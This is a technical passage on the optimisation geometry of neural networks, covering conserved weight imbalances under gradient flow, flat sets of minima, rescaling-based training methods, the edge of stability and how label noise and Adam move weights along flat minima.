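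The first condition excludes every loss whose gradient changes at a bounded rate, because the gradient of such a loss is at most proportional to the distance from the minimum. A loss can meet the condition without a kink. For example, |t|^1.5 has a gradient everywhere, but its slope shrinks only as the square root of |t|. With α = 0.1, a step from any nonzero t within about 0.0056 of zero lands farther from zero than it started.

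The Verdier condition can fail even for simple functions. The minima of max(−x₁² + 2x₂, |x₂|) near the origin lie on the line x₂ = 0. At the point (0.01, 0.0001), one subgradient is (−0.02, 2). Its component along the line is 200 times the distance to the line, and this ratio can grow without bound as points get closer to the origin.

When the conditions hold, the minimum is strongly unstable, meaning that there is a fixed ball around it that gradient descent leaves at least once, for almost every starting point in the ball and all but finitely many step sizes. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, where the weights go or whether the loss ends up lower.

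The published proof for the ReLU example verifies the gradient condition with θ = 1, but the theorem needs θ > 1. Lai's thesis repeats the proof unchanged. The conclusion still holds because the condition is also true with θ = 2. Close to (1, 1, 0) but off the plane x₃ = 0, the slope in x₃ is at least ½ in size and the distance |x₃| is less than 1, so |x₃| is at most 4 times the gradient's length squared. Any exponent works with a suitable constant, because the gradient can't become small near a kink like this one.

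### Moving objects in a video

Josz and Lai's other, much larger application is robust principal component analysis, which splits a data matrix M into a low-rank part, written as a product XYᵀ, and a part with few nonzero entries. It minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of XYᵀ − M. In surveillance footage, the low-rank part captures the background and the other part captures moving objects.

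If M has at least as many zero rows as X has columns, the loss has spurious minima with Y = 0. In the footage, zero rows come from pixels that lack a primary colour in every frame. Josz and Lai prove that some of these minima are strongly unstable. Their proof uses the squared norm of Y minus the squared norm of X, the same kind of function as for |aw − 1|.

In their experiment, M had 62,400 rows and 3,417 columns, and X and Y had 10 columns each, for 658,170 weights in all. They again ran five trials from starting points very close to a spurious minimum, with step sizes of a few millionths. In every trial, the loss eventually dropped below its value at the spurious minimum. At the lower loss, the method detected all the moving objects, whereas near the spurious minimum it would have detected none.

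### Which training losses this covers

The hinge loss, also used in practice, can behave the same way. In the earlier case of two examples labelled 1 and one labelled −1 at the same input, the loss near its minimum is exactly 2/3 + |aw − 1|/3. The weights therefore slide along the hyperbola as before, but each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − α²/9. With α = 0.1, about 89% of the imbalance is left after 100 steps.

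Squared error behaves differently, even for ReLU networks. Inside an activation region, the loss is a polynomial in the weights, so every local minimum there is stable, including the spurious ones. Near an exact fit on the boundary between regions, the gradient is still at most proportional to the errors, and so to the distance from the zero-loss set, and the theorem's gradient condition fails there too. The remaining case is a minimum with positive loss at a kink. The slopes on its two sides needn't shrink as the weights approach it, so the weights could overshoot as they do with the absolute loss, but Josz and Lai give no example with squared error.

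Cross-entropy is also smooth inside an activation region, so its local minima there are stable. Weights that classify every example correctly are never a minimum of this loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The instability theorem also assumes a constant step size and a gradient computed from all the data at every step. Lai extends the stability results, but not the instability theorem, to training on one example at a time in shuffled order, provided that no example's loss has a downward kink like that of −|x|. Stability concerns only sufficiently small steps, so larger steps or noisy gradients could still move the weights along a flat set of a smooth loss.

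## How do the starting weights decide where on the flat set training ends?

Under gradient flow, each ReLU neuron's imbalance (the squared norm of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights and bias) stays constant throughout training. Points on the same flat set can have very different imbalances, so the starting weights limit which points training can reach. In the one-neuron network, training can reach only one point on the flat set from given starting weights.

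### Why the imbalance never changes

Take any hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. Rescaling leaves the loss the same, so L(λw, λb, a/λ) = L(w, b, a) for every positive λ. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

w·∇_w L + b·∂L/∂b − a·∇_a L = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the flat direction (w, b, −a) at every weight setting where it exists, whether or not that setting is a minimum. Gradient flow moves each weight at a speed equal to minus its derivative, so

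d/dt (‖a‖² − ‖w‖² − b²) = −2(a·∇_a L − w·∇_w L − b·∂L/∂b) = 0.

The result holds at any depth, for any data and for any loss without a penalty on the weights. Simon Du, Wei Hu and Jason Lee proved in 2018 that it also holds when the weights pass through the kinks of ReLU. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues derive it from a general theorem about symmetries of the loss, which they compare to Noether's theorem in physics. With finite steps, gradient noise or weight decay, the law no longer holds exactly, as the next section explains.

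### Where one neuron ends up

In the one-neuron network the imbalance is c = a² − w², so gradient flow travels along a curve on which a² − w² is constant. For positive weights this curve crosses the hyperbola of minima, aw = 1, exactly once, and training ends there. At the crossing,

(a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w² = c² + 4,

so the sharpness a² + w² is √(c² + 4). In the table, 0⁺ means a value barely above zero.

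| Start (a, w) | Imbalance | End (a, w) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0⁺) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| (0⁺, 2) | −4 | (0.49, 2.06) | 4.47 |
| (10, 0⁺) | 100 | (10.00, 0.10) | 100.02 |

In the third row, training ends close to, but not at, the minimum nearest to (2, 0), which is about (2.11, 0.47).

The imbalance also sets the speed of training. The product p = aw changes at the rate

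dp/dt = √(c² + 4p²)·(1 − p),

which involves only p and the constant c. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, derive an equation of this kind for a neuron with several incoming weights, and stress that such a reduction is possible only in very specific cases.

In larger networks, the imbalances alone don't determine the endpoint. The network with 1,201 parameters has 100 hidden neurons, so gradient flow conserves 100 imbalances. With 200 training examples, the zero-loss set has 1,001 dimensions, and fixing the imbalances generally leaves 901. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are not all zero, exactly one point on its rescaling curve has a given imbalance. The imbalances therefore determine which rescaled copy of the final network training reaches, but the function that network computes depends on the whole training path.

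### Which symmetries give conserved quantities

A flat direction caused by a symmetry is always perpendicular to the loss gradient, but this alone does not guarantee a conserved quantity. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) obtains conservation laws by integrating this condition along the training path, which works if some function of the weights has a gradient that points along the flat direction everywhere. For rescaling, that function is the imbalance, whose gradient is −2(w, b, −a). *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) compares several published criteria for when the integration succeeds.

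Some known conserved quantities are:

| Component | Conserved under gradient flow |
|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | ‖a‖² − ‖w‖² − b² |
| Two ReLU neurons i and j that are always on | also aᵢ·aⱼ − wᵢ·wⱼ − bᵢbⱼ |
| Linear layer without biases, incoming matrix W, outgoing matrix A | every entry of AᵀA − WWᵀ |
| Unit followed by batch normalisation | ‖w‖² + b² |
| Neuron feeding the outputs of a classifier trained with cross-entropy | the sum of its outgoing weights |

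A linear network can have fewer conserved quantities than flat directions. The network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs from the section on exact flatness has 400 flat directions, but the conserved matrix AᵀA − WWᵀ is symmetric and 20 × 20, so it has only 210 independent entries.

Marcotte and colleagues also ask whether the known lists are complete. They call a function of the weights a conservation law if gradient flow keeps it constant for every data set, and they count the independent laws with tools from Lie algebra. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, they prove that there are exactly as many independent laws as hidden neurons, so the list of imbalances is complete. The matrix AᵀA − WWᵀ also gives a complete set of laws for linear networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they have numerical evidence of completeness but no proof. *Transformative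 or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the analysis to convolutional networks and transformers. It identifies all the laws of a single attention layer and shows that adding a skip connection around a block doesn't change the block's laws.

*Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) studies training on data enlarged by a finite set of transformations, such as rotated copies of each image. It proves that, for a common type of classification loss, enlarging the data this way creates no new conserved quantities except in rare cases. With squared error, it can create new ones in some architectures.

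Gegenfurtner and colleagues looked for conservation laws that hold only in part of weight space, and found that some symmetries of three-layer networks give such laws and others do not. Always-on neurons have extra conserved quantities, listed in the second row of the table. Ten always-on neurons in a layer have 55 conserved quantities instead of 10, because they act like a linear layer. The extra quantities are conserved only while the neurons' incoming weights and biases stay positive.

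The other symmetry, hidden bends, does not give a conserved quantity. Suppose an inner neuron with bias b feeds an outer neuron with bias g through a weight u. When the bend is hidden, raising b by t and lowering g by ut leaves the function unchanged. Training moves the weights perpendicular to this change, so b always moves u times as fast as g. If u were constant, b − ug would be conserved, but training changes u as well. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that no other conserved quantity replaces it.

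### When a good minimum is out of reach

The conserved imbalances can cut the weights that training could reach into separate pieces. In a ReLU network with one output, each neuron in the last hidden layer has a single outgoing weight a, with

a² = ‖w‖² + c,

where w now includes the bias. If c is positive, a² can't fall below c, so a can't pass through zero and keeps its starting sign forever. If c is negative, a can reach zero while w is still nonzero, and it can continue to the other side. If c is exactly zero, a can vanish only together with w, and gradient flow can't get through that point, so the sign is again fixed.

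Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, count the pieces for networks with one hidden layer, where a bias counts as an extra input:

| Inputs | Outputs | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| two or more | two or more | 1 |
| two or more | one | 2 for each neuron with positive imbalance, multiplied together |
| one | two or more | 2 for each neuron with negative imbalance, multiplied together |
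| one | one | 2 for each neuron with nonzero imbalance, multiplied together |

In the second row, ten neurons with positive imbalance give 1,024 pieces, one for each pattern of signs. Pieces with the same number of positive signs are reordered copies of each other, so only 11 differ by more than reordering.

A split does harm only if the piece where training starts contains no good minima. Nurisso and colleagues built such a case with two ReLU neurons without biases and 8,000 points from the unit square, labelled −(x₁ + x₂). The labels are never positive, so fitting them requires at least one negative outgoing weight. When both neurons started with positive outgoing weights and an imbalance of 0.1, the outgoing weights stayed positive and the fit was poor. When the second neuron started with an imbalance of −0.1 instead, its outgoing weight still started positive but crossed zero during training,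 and the network learned the function. They used gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, which changed the imbalances by less than 1%.

They also trained networks with 2 to 9 hidden neurons on a medical classification task, with 100 random starts for each setting. Average test loss was lower when more neurons had negative imbalance. The loss depended on the number of these neurons rather than their share of the layer, so adding neurons with positive imbalance didn't help much.

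Ordinary random starting weights rarely cause the problem. A neuron with 10 inputs and a bias has a 0.7% chance of positive imbalance if its 12 weights all come from the same normal distribution. Nurisso and colleagues find that this probability becomes negligible under common initialisation schemes when there are many inputs and hidden neurons. A wide network can also tolerate some stuck neurons as long as enough of them have each sign.

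In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) show that in deeper networks, only bottlenecks can split the reachable weights into separate pieces. A bottleneck is a hidden neuron with only one incoming or only one outgoing connection. In a fully connected network with one output and several neurons in each hidden layer, the neurons of the last hidden layer are bottlenecks, and the same rule applies as for one hidden layer.

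In networks with missing connections, a neuron can be stuck even if its own imbalance is negative. Suppose some earlier neurons affect the output only through a neuron v, which has a single outgoing weight. If we add up the imbalances of v and these neurons, the weights between them cancel, leaving the square of v's outgoing weight minus the squares of the weights that enter the group from outside. If this total is positive, v's outgoing weight can't change sign. In an experiment with the same target −(x₁ + x₂), v had an imbalance of −3 in both runs. The run with a group total of −1 reached the minimum, and the run with a group total of 1 did not.

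Conservation also prevents neurons from dying completely. A group of neurons can lose all its connections to the input and output only if its imbalances add up to exactly zero, which has probability zero for random starting weights. Even then, gradient flow can't remove all these connections in finite time.

### Why equivalent weights train differently

After one gradient step, two rescaled copies of a network are usually no longer rescalings of each other. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by λ and its outgoing weights are divided by λ. The gradient of the incoming weights is then divided by λ, so their relative change shrinks by a factor of λ². The relative change in the outgoing weights grows by the same factor.

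For example, the one-neuron network computes 0.5·ReLU(x) both at a = w = 0.707 and at a = 5, w = 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, one step from the first setting raises the product aw from 0.5 to 0.55. One step from the second setting raises a to 5.005 and w to 0.35, so aw jumps from 0.5 to 1.75, which is further from the target of 1.

We can deal with this either by changing the update so that rescaled copies stay rescaled copies, or by choosing a good copy and training from there.

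### Path-SGD

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) took the first approach in *Path-SGD*. Their method divides the gradient for each weight by a number that depends on the other weights. For a weight e, each path from an input to an output through e contributes the product of the squares of its other weights, and the number is the sum of these products. If rescaling multiplies e by λ, this number falls by a factor of λ² and the gradient falls by a factor of λ, so the step grows by a factor of λ, just as e did.

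The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a forward and backward pass on a single extra example computes all the sums. With a typical batch of 100 examples, this adds about 1% to the computation.

They trained networks of the same size as in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier on four sets of small images. To create unbalanced starting weights, they picked 2,000 neurons at random and rescaled each by a random factor, typically around 10. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, again did much worse from these weights than from balanced ones. So did AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight. Path-SGD produced identical curves from both starts. From balanced weights, it often reached the same loss sooner than the other two methods and sometimes had a lower test error, though SGD's test error was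 slightly lower on one data set.

In the one-neuron network, each small step of Path-SGD changes a and w by the same percentage, so it conserves their ratio rather than the imbalance. The final weights can then be very unbalanced and the minimum very sharp, but this doesn't slow Path-SGD, because its steps adapt to the scale of the weights.

### Teleportation

Teleportation moves the weights to another point with the same loss and continues training from there. According to *Level Set Teleportation* (2024), Marco Armenta and Pierre-Marc Jodoin began by applying random symmetries to the weights during training. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) instead searches the equivalent weights for those with the largest gradient. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) explains that, as in the proof of the linear rate, a larger gradient guarantees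 a larger drop in the loss on the next step if the step size is small enough.

Points with larger gradients can also have higher curvature. On the one-neuron curve aw = p, the squared gradient is (p − 1)²(a² + w²), which grows without bound along the curve. Near the minima the sharpness is also about a² + w², so the largest safe step shrinks as fast as the squared gradient grows. Teleporting to a point with a larger gradient therefore helps here only if the step size was smaller than necessary.

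*ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, gives a different justification for teleportation. Where the gradient's length is stationary among weights of equal loss, the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian, so the next gradient step lies along the same line as the Newton step. On the one-neuron curve, the only such point is a = w, where the gradient is shortest. Known convergence results don't settle whether teleportation helps either, since under the PL condition gradient descent with teleportation has only the standard linear rate.

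The 2022 experiments reported faster training on two standard test functions, on a small regression network, and on a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons that classified handwritten digits. Each teleportation step needs two compute-heavy inverse operations per layer. *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration* (2025) uses a projection instead, and reports gains on larger image sets, time series and a language data set, with momentum and Adam as well as plain SGD. Zhao and colleagues still list larger models and harder tasks as the next step for teleportation.

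### Path-conditioned rescaling

In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescale the weights once, before training starts. Rescaling doesn't change the products of weights along each path through the network. Under gradient flow, the vector of these products moves along the loss gradient multiplied by a matrix called the path kernel, which rescaling does change. They choose the rescaling that brings the path kernel as close as possible to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that gradient flow treats all directions more equally.

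If a neuron has several incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a, its path products are the entries of aw. Its path kernel is a²I + wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. When ‖w‖ is ten times |a|, the kernel amplifies changes in the length of aw 101 times as much as changes in its direction.

The full path kernel is too large to compute, since ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 10⁵³ paths. But the criterion needs only one number per weight, essentially the sum that Path-SGD divides by, and one backward pass computes them all. The best rescaling is then the solution to a convex problem with one unknown per hidden neuron. For a single neuron, the solution has ‖w‖ = |a|.

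With rescaling, fully connected networks of different depths reached 99% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the data). A convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy with rescaling, compared with 77% without it and 77% with an earlier method that rebalances the weights at every step. Computing the rescaling took 22% to 103% as long as one epoch.

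If all layers have the same large width and the weights have standard starting sizes, the criterion is already nearly satisfied and the method has little effect. It has more effect when layer widths vary or the starting weights are small. In networks that compress images of digits and reconstruct them, the benefit grew as the middle layer got narrower. Larger step sizes reduced the benefit. Lebeurrier and colleagues leave transformers and optimisers such as Adam to future work.

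### Soft gauge fixing

Terin's soft gauge fixing instead adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the average of (log ‖w‖ − log ‖a‖)² over the neurons, multiplied by a strength μ. It pushes each neuron towards equal incoming and outgoing norms. Rescaling can balance the norms without changing the function, so the penalty, unlike weight decay, doesn't pull the network away from an exact fit. In the one-neuron network, (1, 1) becomes the only minimum with positive weights.

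Terin tested the method on a noisy one-dimensional curve with 20 hidden neurons. A weak penalty (μ = 0.05) made no clear difference to the validation error, which was 0.5156 compared with 0.5169 without the penalty. A stronger one (μ = 0.5) raised the error to 0.63. With a step size of 0.02, training was unstable without the penalty. Setting μ = 0.2 made it stable but raised the validation error from 0.521 to 0.568.

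### Is balance the best choice?

Starting from a = 2 and w = 0.05, the methods take the one-neuron network to different ends of the same flat set:

| Method | End (a, w) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| Path-SGD with small steps | (6.32, 0.16) | 40 |
| Teleportation to the longest gradient | no best point exists | unbounded |
| Path-conditioned rescaling, then gradient flow | (1, 1) | 2 |
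| Soft gauge fixing | (1, 1) | 2 |

The two methods that balance the weights find the least sharp minimum, but balance can slow early training. Gradient flow needs about 0.15 units of time to raise aw from 0.1 to 0.5 from the unbalanced start, and 1.1 from the balanced copy, a = w = 0.316. The unbalanced start is faster because its larger outgoing weight speeds up the growth of the incoming weight, which accounts for nearly all the increase in aw.

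*Get rich quick* (2024) finds a similar effect in larger networks. It derives exact solutions for a small model and extends the analysis to linear networks and ReLU-like networks with one hidden layer. Unbalanced starting weights that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning, in which the hidden neurons adapt to the data instead of staying close to their random starting values. The theory doesn't yet cover deeper nonlinear networks.

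## How do step size, gradient noise and weight decay move the weights along the flat set?

Gradient flow keeps each neuron's imbalance fixed, but real training takes finite steps, usually computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, and often adds a penalty on the weights. Each of these can change the imbalance and move the weights along the flat set. Large steps push the weights away from minima that are too sharp for the step size. Label noise makes the weights drift slowly, usually but not always towards lower sharpness. Weight decay pulls the weights towards smaller norms.

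### The highest sharpness a step size allows

Along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss near a minimum is about ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum. A gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. This shrinks the distance if ηλ is between 0 and 2, and enlarges it if ηλ is above 2. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η. Flat directions have λ = 0, so they don't affect this limit.

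In the one-neuron network, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + w². With step size η = 0.2, the stability limit on sharpness is 2/η = 10, so the stable minima are on the part of the hyperbola between (a, w) = (3.15, 0.32) and (0.32, 3.15).

If gradient flow would lead to a sharper minimum, finite steps can move the weights to a less sharp one. As noted earlier, each step multiplies the imbalance a² − w² by 1 − η²r², where r = aw − 1 is the error, so large errors shrink it quickly. Suppose training starts at a = 3.3 and w = 0.35 with η = 0.2. Gradient flow would end at a minimum with sharpness 10.95, but gradient descent overshoots the hyperbola by more each time:

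| Step | Error r | Imbalance | Sharpness of the minimum with this imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 10.77 | 10.95 |
| 5 | −0.36 | 10.65 | 10.84 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 10.13 | 10.33 |
| 15 | −0.64 | 9.14 | 9.35 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 8.73 | 8.95 |
| end | 0 | 8.67 | 8.90 |

The error grows until the sharpness falls below 10, then dies out, and the weights settle at about (2.96, 0.34).

This doesn't always work. From a = 4 and w = 0.26, where the sharpness is about 16, the error grows so fast that w is negative after five steps. The ReLU is then off, and the loss stays at ½.

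### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that larger networks often train at this limit. When every step uses all the data, the sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run. They called this the edge of stability.

*Rod Flow* (2026) describes three phases. At first the sharpness is below 2/η, the loss falls steadily, and gradient flow is a good approximation. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, the gradient spikes and fluctuates wildly. The oscillations then become smooth and regular, and the sharpness stays near 2/η.

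In the one-neuron example, the oscillations reduce the sharpness, which explains why it doesn't keep rising, but nothing raises it again afterwards. In larger networks, gradient flow tends to increase the sharpness, an effect called progressive sharpening. According to *Edge Flow* (2026), the oscillations die down once the sharpness falls below 2/η, and progressive sharpening then raises it again. The paper's continuous-time model reproduces both the spikes in the loss and the oscillation of the sharpness.

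The same limit applies far from any minimum. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it by comparing consecutive updates. Subtracting one gradient descent update from the next gives

next step = (I − ηH) × current step,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian averaged over the line between the two points. If H has an eigenvalue above 2/η, successive steps grow in that direction. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that changing the optimiser affects training only near and at the edge.

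### Large steps can change the function

All the minima on the hyperbola compute the same function, but in larger networks the step size can also affect which function training finds. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks, which have one linear neuron per input feature. The network's coefficient for feature j is βⱼ = aⱼwⱼ. With fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data. Gradient flow from small starting weights tends to find a sparse set, with few nonzero coefficients.

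Each step multiplies neuron j's imbalance by 1 − η²gⱼ², where gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to βⱼ. Sanyal and colleagues follow two effects of this:

- The **Gain** measures how much imbalance a neuron has lost. It grows by about (ηgⱼ)² per step, whatever the sign of the slope. Neurons whose coefficients should be nonzero often have the largest slopes and lose the most. This makes their coefficients more costly in the penalty that training implicitly minimises, which favours less sharp solutions with more nonzero coefficients.
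- The **Drift** changes by about ⅔(ηgⱼ)³ per step, so it has the same sign as the slope. It can work with or against the Gain.

Before the edge of stability, slopes tend to keep their signs, and the Drift and the Gain both build up. At the edge, the slopes change sign at almost every step, so the changes in the Drift nearly cancel while the Gain keeps growing. In one sparse regression problem, training with a step size of 0.3 stayed below the edge and found a sparser solution than training with a step size of 0.4, which reached the edge. In other cases the Drift outweighs the Gain, and large steps lead to sharper, sparser solutions.

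### Steps that don't shrink with the error

When gradient descent converges to a stable minimum, the error shrinks to zero and the imbalance stops changing. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so on the one-neuron loss each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²/(a² + w²), however small the error is. This is why the method reaches the least sharp minima in Josz's theorem.

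The theorem allows step sizes of β/(k + 1)^(1/c) at step k, for any c of at least 2 and small enough β. A larger c makes the steps shrink more slowly, which helps reduce the imbalance but slows the decrease in the loss. Josz finds c = 4 a good compromise. The method also works on (xy² − 1)², where the corresponding conserved quantity is 2x² − y². The weights end at about (0.79, ±1.12), the least sharp minima of that loss.

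### Noisy labels keep the weights moving

Noise in the labels also keeps the error from vanishing. Suppose the label for the one-neuron network is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability at each step. The average label is still 1, so the minima of the average loss still form the hyperbola aw = 1, but even there the error at each step is 0.5 in size. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9975, which halves it in about 280 steps. Fluctuations in aw make the decay somewhat faster. With half the step size, the imbalance takes four times as long to halve.

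The same drift happens without random labels if the data contain two examples at x = 1, labelled 1.5 and 0.5, and each step uses only one of them. If each step uses both, the errors cancel on the hyperbola and the drift stops.

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, give a condition for this decay. If g is the derivative of the sampled loss with respect to aw, the average squared imbalance shrinks when η² times the average of g⁴ is less than twice the average of g². Rare, very large errors can violate this condition, because a step with η|g| above √2 makes the imbalance larger. They also use the effect to make noisy training favour weights of −1 and 1, by writing each weight as a suitably chosen function of two trainable numbers. On a test problem from physics, this method did as well as a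 tuned penalty.

### Noise can destabilise an exact fit

If the network fits every example exactly, the gradient of every example is zero and the drift stops. But small batches still lower the maximum sharpness at which training is stable. For example, we can add a second training example to the one-neuron network, x = −1 with label 0. For positive w, the neuron is off on this example, so the network fits it exactly. The average loss is ¼(aw − 1)², and its sharpness on the hyperbola is (a² + w²)/2. With η = 0.2, full-batch gradient descent is stable if this sharpness is at most 10. If each step uses one random example, a step on x = −1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a step on x = 1 multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.2(a² + w²). The error shrinks only if a² + w² is below 10, so the sharpness of the average loss must be below 5.

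*The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) uses this kind of stability analysis to explain why SGD favours less sharp minima. In numerical experiments in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SGD repeatedly left sharp valleys before it became confined to one valley. Stronger noise prolonged this exploration and made a less sharp final minimum more likely.

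### The theory of slow drift

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the drift for general losses with a smooth set of minima. This set is like the floor of a valley. Noise pushes the weights a little way up the walls, and the gradient brings them back within roughly 1/η steps, so their typical distance from the floor is proportional to √η.

At distance x from the floor, the loss is about ½κx², where κ is the curvature across the valley. At a given x, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so the gradient has a small component along the valley. This component doesn't average to zero, because x² is positive on both sides of the floor. Each step is the step size η times the gradient, and x² is itself proportional to η, so the weights move along the valley a distance proportional to η² per step. Noticeable movement therefore takes about 1/η² steps.

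For fresh label noise of variance σ² and one example per step, the average movement per step is

−(η²σ²/4) × the gradient of the Hessian's trace along the flat set.

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so this drift reduces the total curvature but not necessarily the largest eigenvalue. In the one-neuron network the trace is a² + w², and by the formula each step removes a fraction η²σ² of the imbalance. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 this fraction is 0.0025, as before.

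An earlier analysis by Guy Blanc and colleagues in 2020 covered only about η^(−1.6) steps. For η = 0.01 that is about 1,600, too few for the weights to move far. The new theory covers a multiple of 10,000 steps at the same η, but it is exact only in the limit of small step sizes and requires a smooth loss whose Hessian has constant rank on the set of minima.

The theory also covers noise with a component along the flat set, which makes the weights take a random walk along it. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights also drift towards points where the product of the positive Hessian eigenvalues is smaller. But equal noise in all directions is a poor model of sampling noise, since each example's gradient is perpendicular to the rescaling directions. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) shows that, on a one-neuron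 loss, the imbalance decays to zero under SGD but diverges under gradient descent with equal noise in all directions.

*On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise* (Menon, Stromme and Vacher, 2026) studies noise that is weaker, or absent, along symmetry directions. For a loss that depends only on the length of the weight vector, these directions lie along a sphere. Noise along the sphere pushes the weights outwards, because a straight step along a tangent increases the radius. Without this noise, the weights stay closer to the origin. In general, reducing or removing noise along symmetry directions favours points with a small set of equivalent weights. The theorem covers only symmetries that preserve distances, such as rotations, so it doesn't apply to ReLU rescaling.

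The drift can also change the function the network computes. Li, Wang and Arora analyse a linear model in which each coefficient is u² − v², assuming that only k of the d true coefficients are nonzero. With inputs of ±1, the trace is proportional to the sum of all u² and v², so label noise favours coefficients with a small total size. SGD with label noise needs on the order of k·ln d examples to find the true coefficients from almost any starting weights, while gradient descent from very large starting weights needs on the order of d. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, k·ln d is about 92.

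### Adam reduces a different quantity

Most large networks are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) extends the theory of slow drift to Adam and similar methods. Under label noise, SGD reduces the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, while Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of those entries.

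In the one-neuron network, SGD therefore reduces a² + w² and Adam reduces a + w. Both sums are smallest at (1, 1) on the hyperbola, so the two methods drift to the same point. They differ in the model with coefficients u² − v² and inputs of ±1, where SGD favours a small sum of the coefficients' absolute values and Adam favours a small sum of the square roots of those values. For example, the coefficients (1, 0) and (½, ½) both sum to 1, but their square roots sum to 1 and 1.41. If both fit the data, Adam favours the sparse one and SGD favours neither.

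In experiments on this type of model, Adam recovered sparse coefficients from less data than SGD. It did no better than SGD in deep matrix factorisation, probably because Adam's criterion doesn't favour low-rank matrices.

The theory assumes that 1 − β₂, which sets how quickly Adam updates its estimate of gradient sizes, is on the order of η². At the common settings η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, 1 − β₂ is a thousand times η². The result also depends on gradient noise. Cattaneo and colleagues argued in 2024 that full-batch Adam at common settings tends to increase sharpness.

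### Equal noise doesn't mean equal weights

The imbalance of a neuron with several weights doesn't always shrink to zero. For any ReLU neuron, let g_w be the gradient of the sampled loss with respect to the incoming weights and bias, and g_a the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights. Since rescaling doesn't change the loss, the terms proportional to η cancel, and a step changes the imbalance by exactly

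η²(‖g_a‖² − ‖g_w‖²).

The imbalance therefore stops drifting when the incoming and outgoing gradients have the same average squared size. Ziyin and colleagues call this the law of balance.

The two norms can still differ when the drift stops. Take a neuron without a bias, with 10 standard normal inputs, incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a, and suppose that the remaining errors are only label noise of variance σ². The average squared gradient is σ²‖w‖²/2 for a and 10σ²a²/2 for w. The drift stops when these are equal, at ‖w‖² = 10a², which is also the point on the rescaling curve with the lowest trace.

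Ziyin and colleagues tested the law on a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs. Because the network has as many inputs as outputs, the same calculation predicts equal norms for the two layers. SGD reached roughly equal norms, and the noise in the two layers balanced almost exactly. They also proved that the noise has full rank for every neuron that is active on some of the data, provided that the inputs and the label noise vary in all directions.

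### When noise increases sharpness

The results showing that label noise lowers the trace assume one output or equally strong noise on every output. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that unequal noise can raise the trace instead. At small step sizes, SGD favours the minima where the gradients of individual batches are smallest on average, and these can be sharp.

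A linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs can illustrate how step size, gradient noise and weight decay move the weights along the flat set. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the network should copy each input to the matching output. One solution sends each input through its own hidden neuron, with the four weights on these paths equal to 1 and the other four equal to 0. Its sharpness is 2 and its Hessian trace is 8, the lowest values any solution can have.

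Now suppose the label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and 10 on the second. The weight from the first neuron to the second output is zero, but it still receives a large noisy gradient, proportional to the first neuron's value. A smaller incoming weight for this neuron reduces that noise, and its outgoing weight has to grow to compensate. The average squared gradient is smallest at these weights:

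| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.38 | 2.67 |
| Second neuron | 1.19 | 0.84 |

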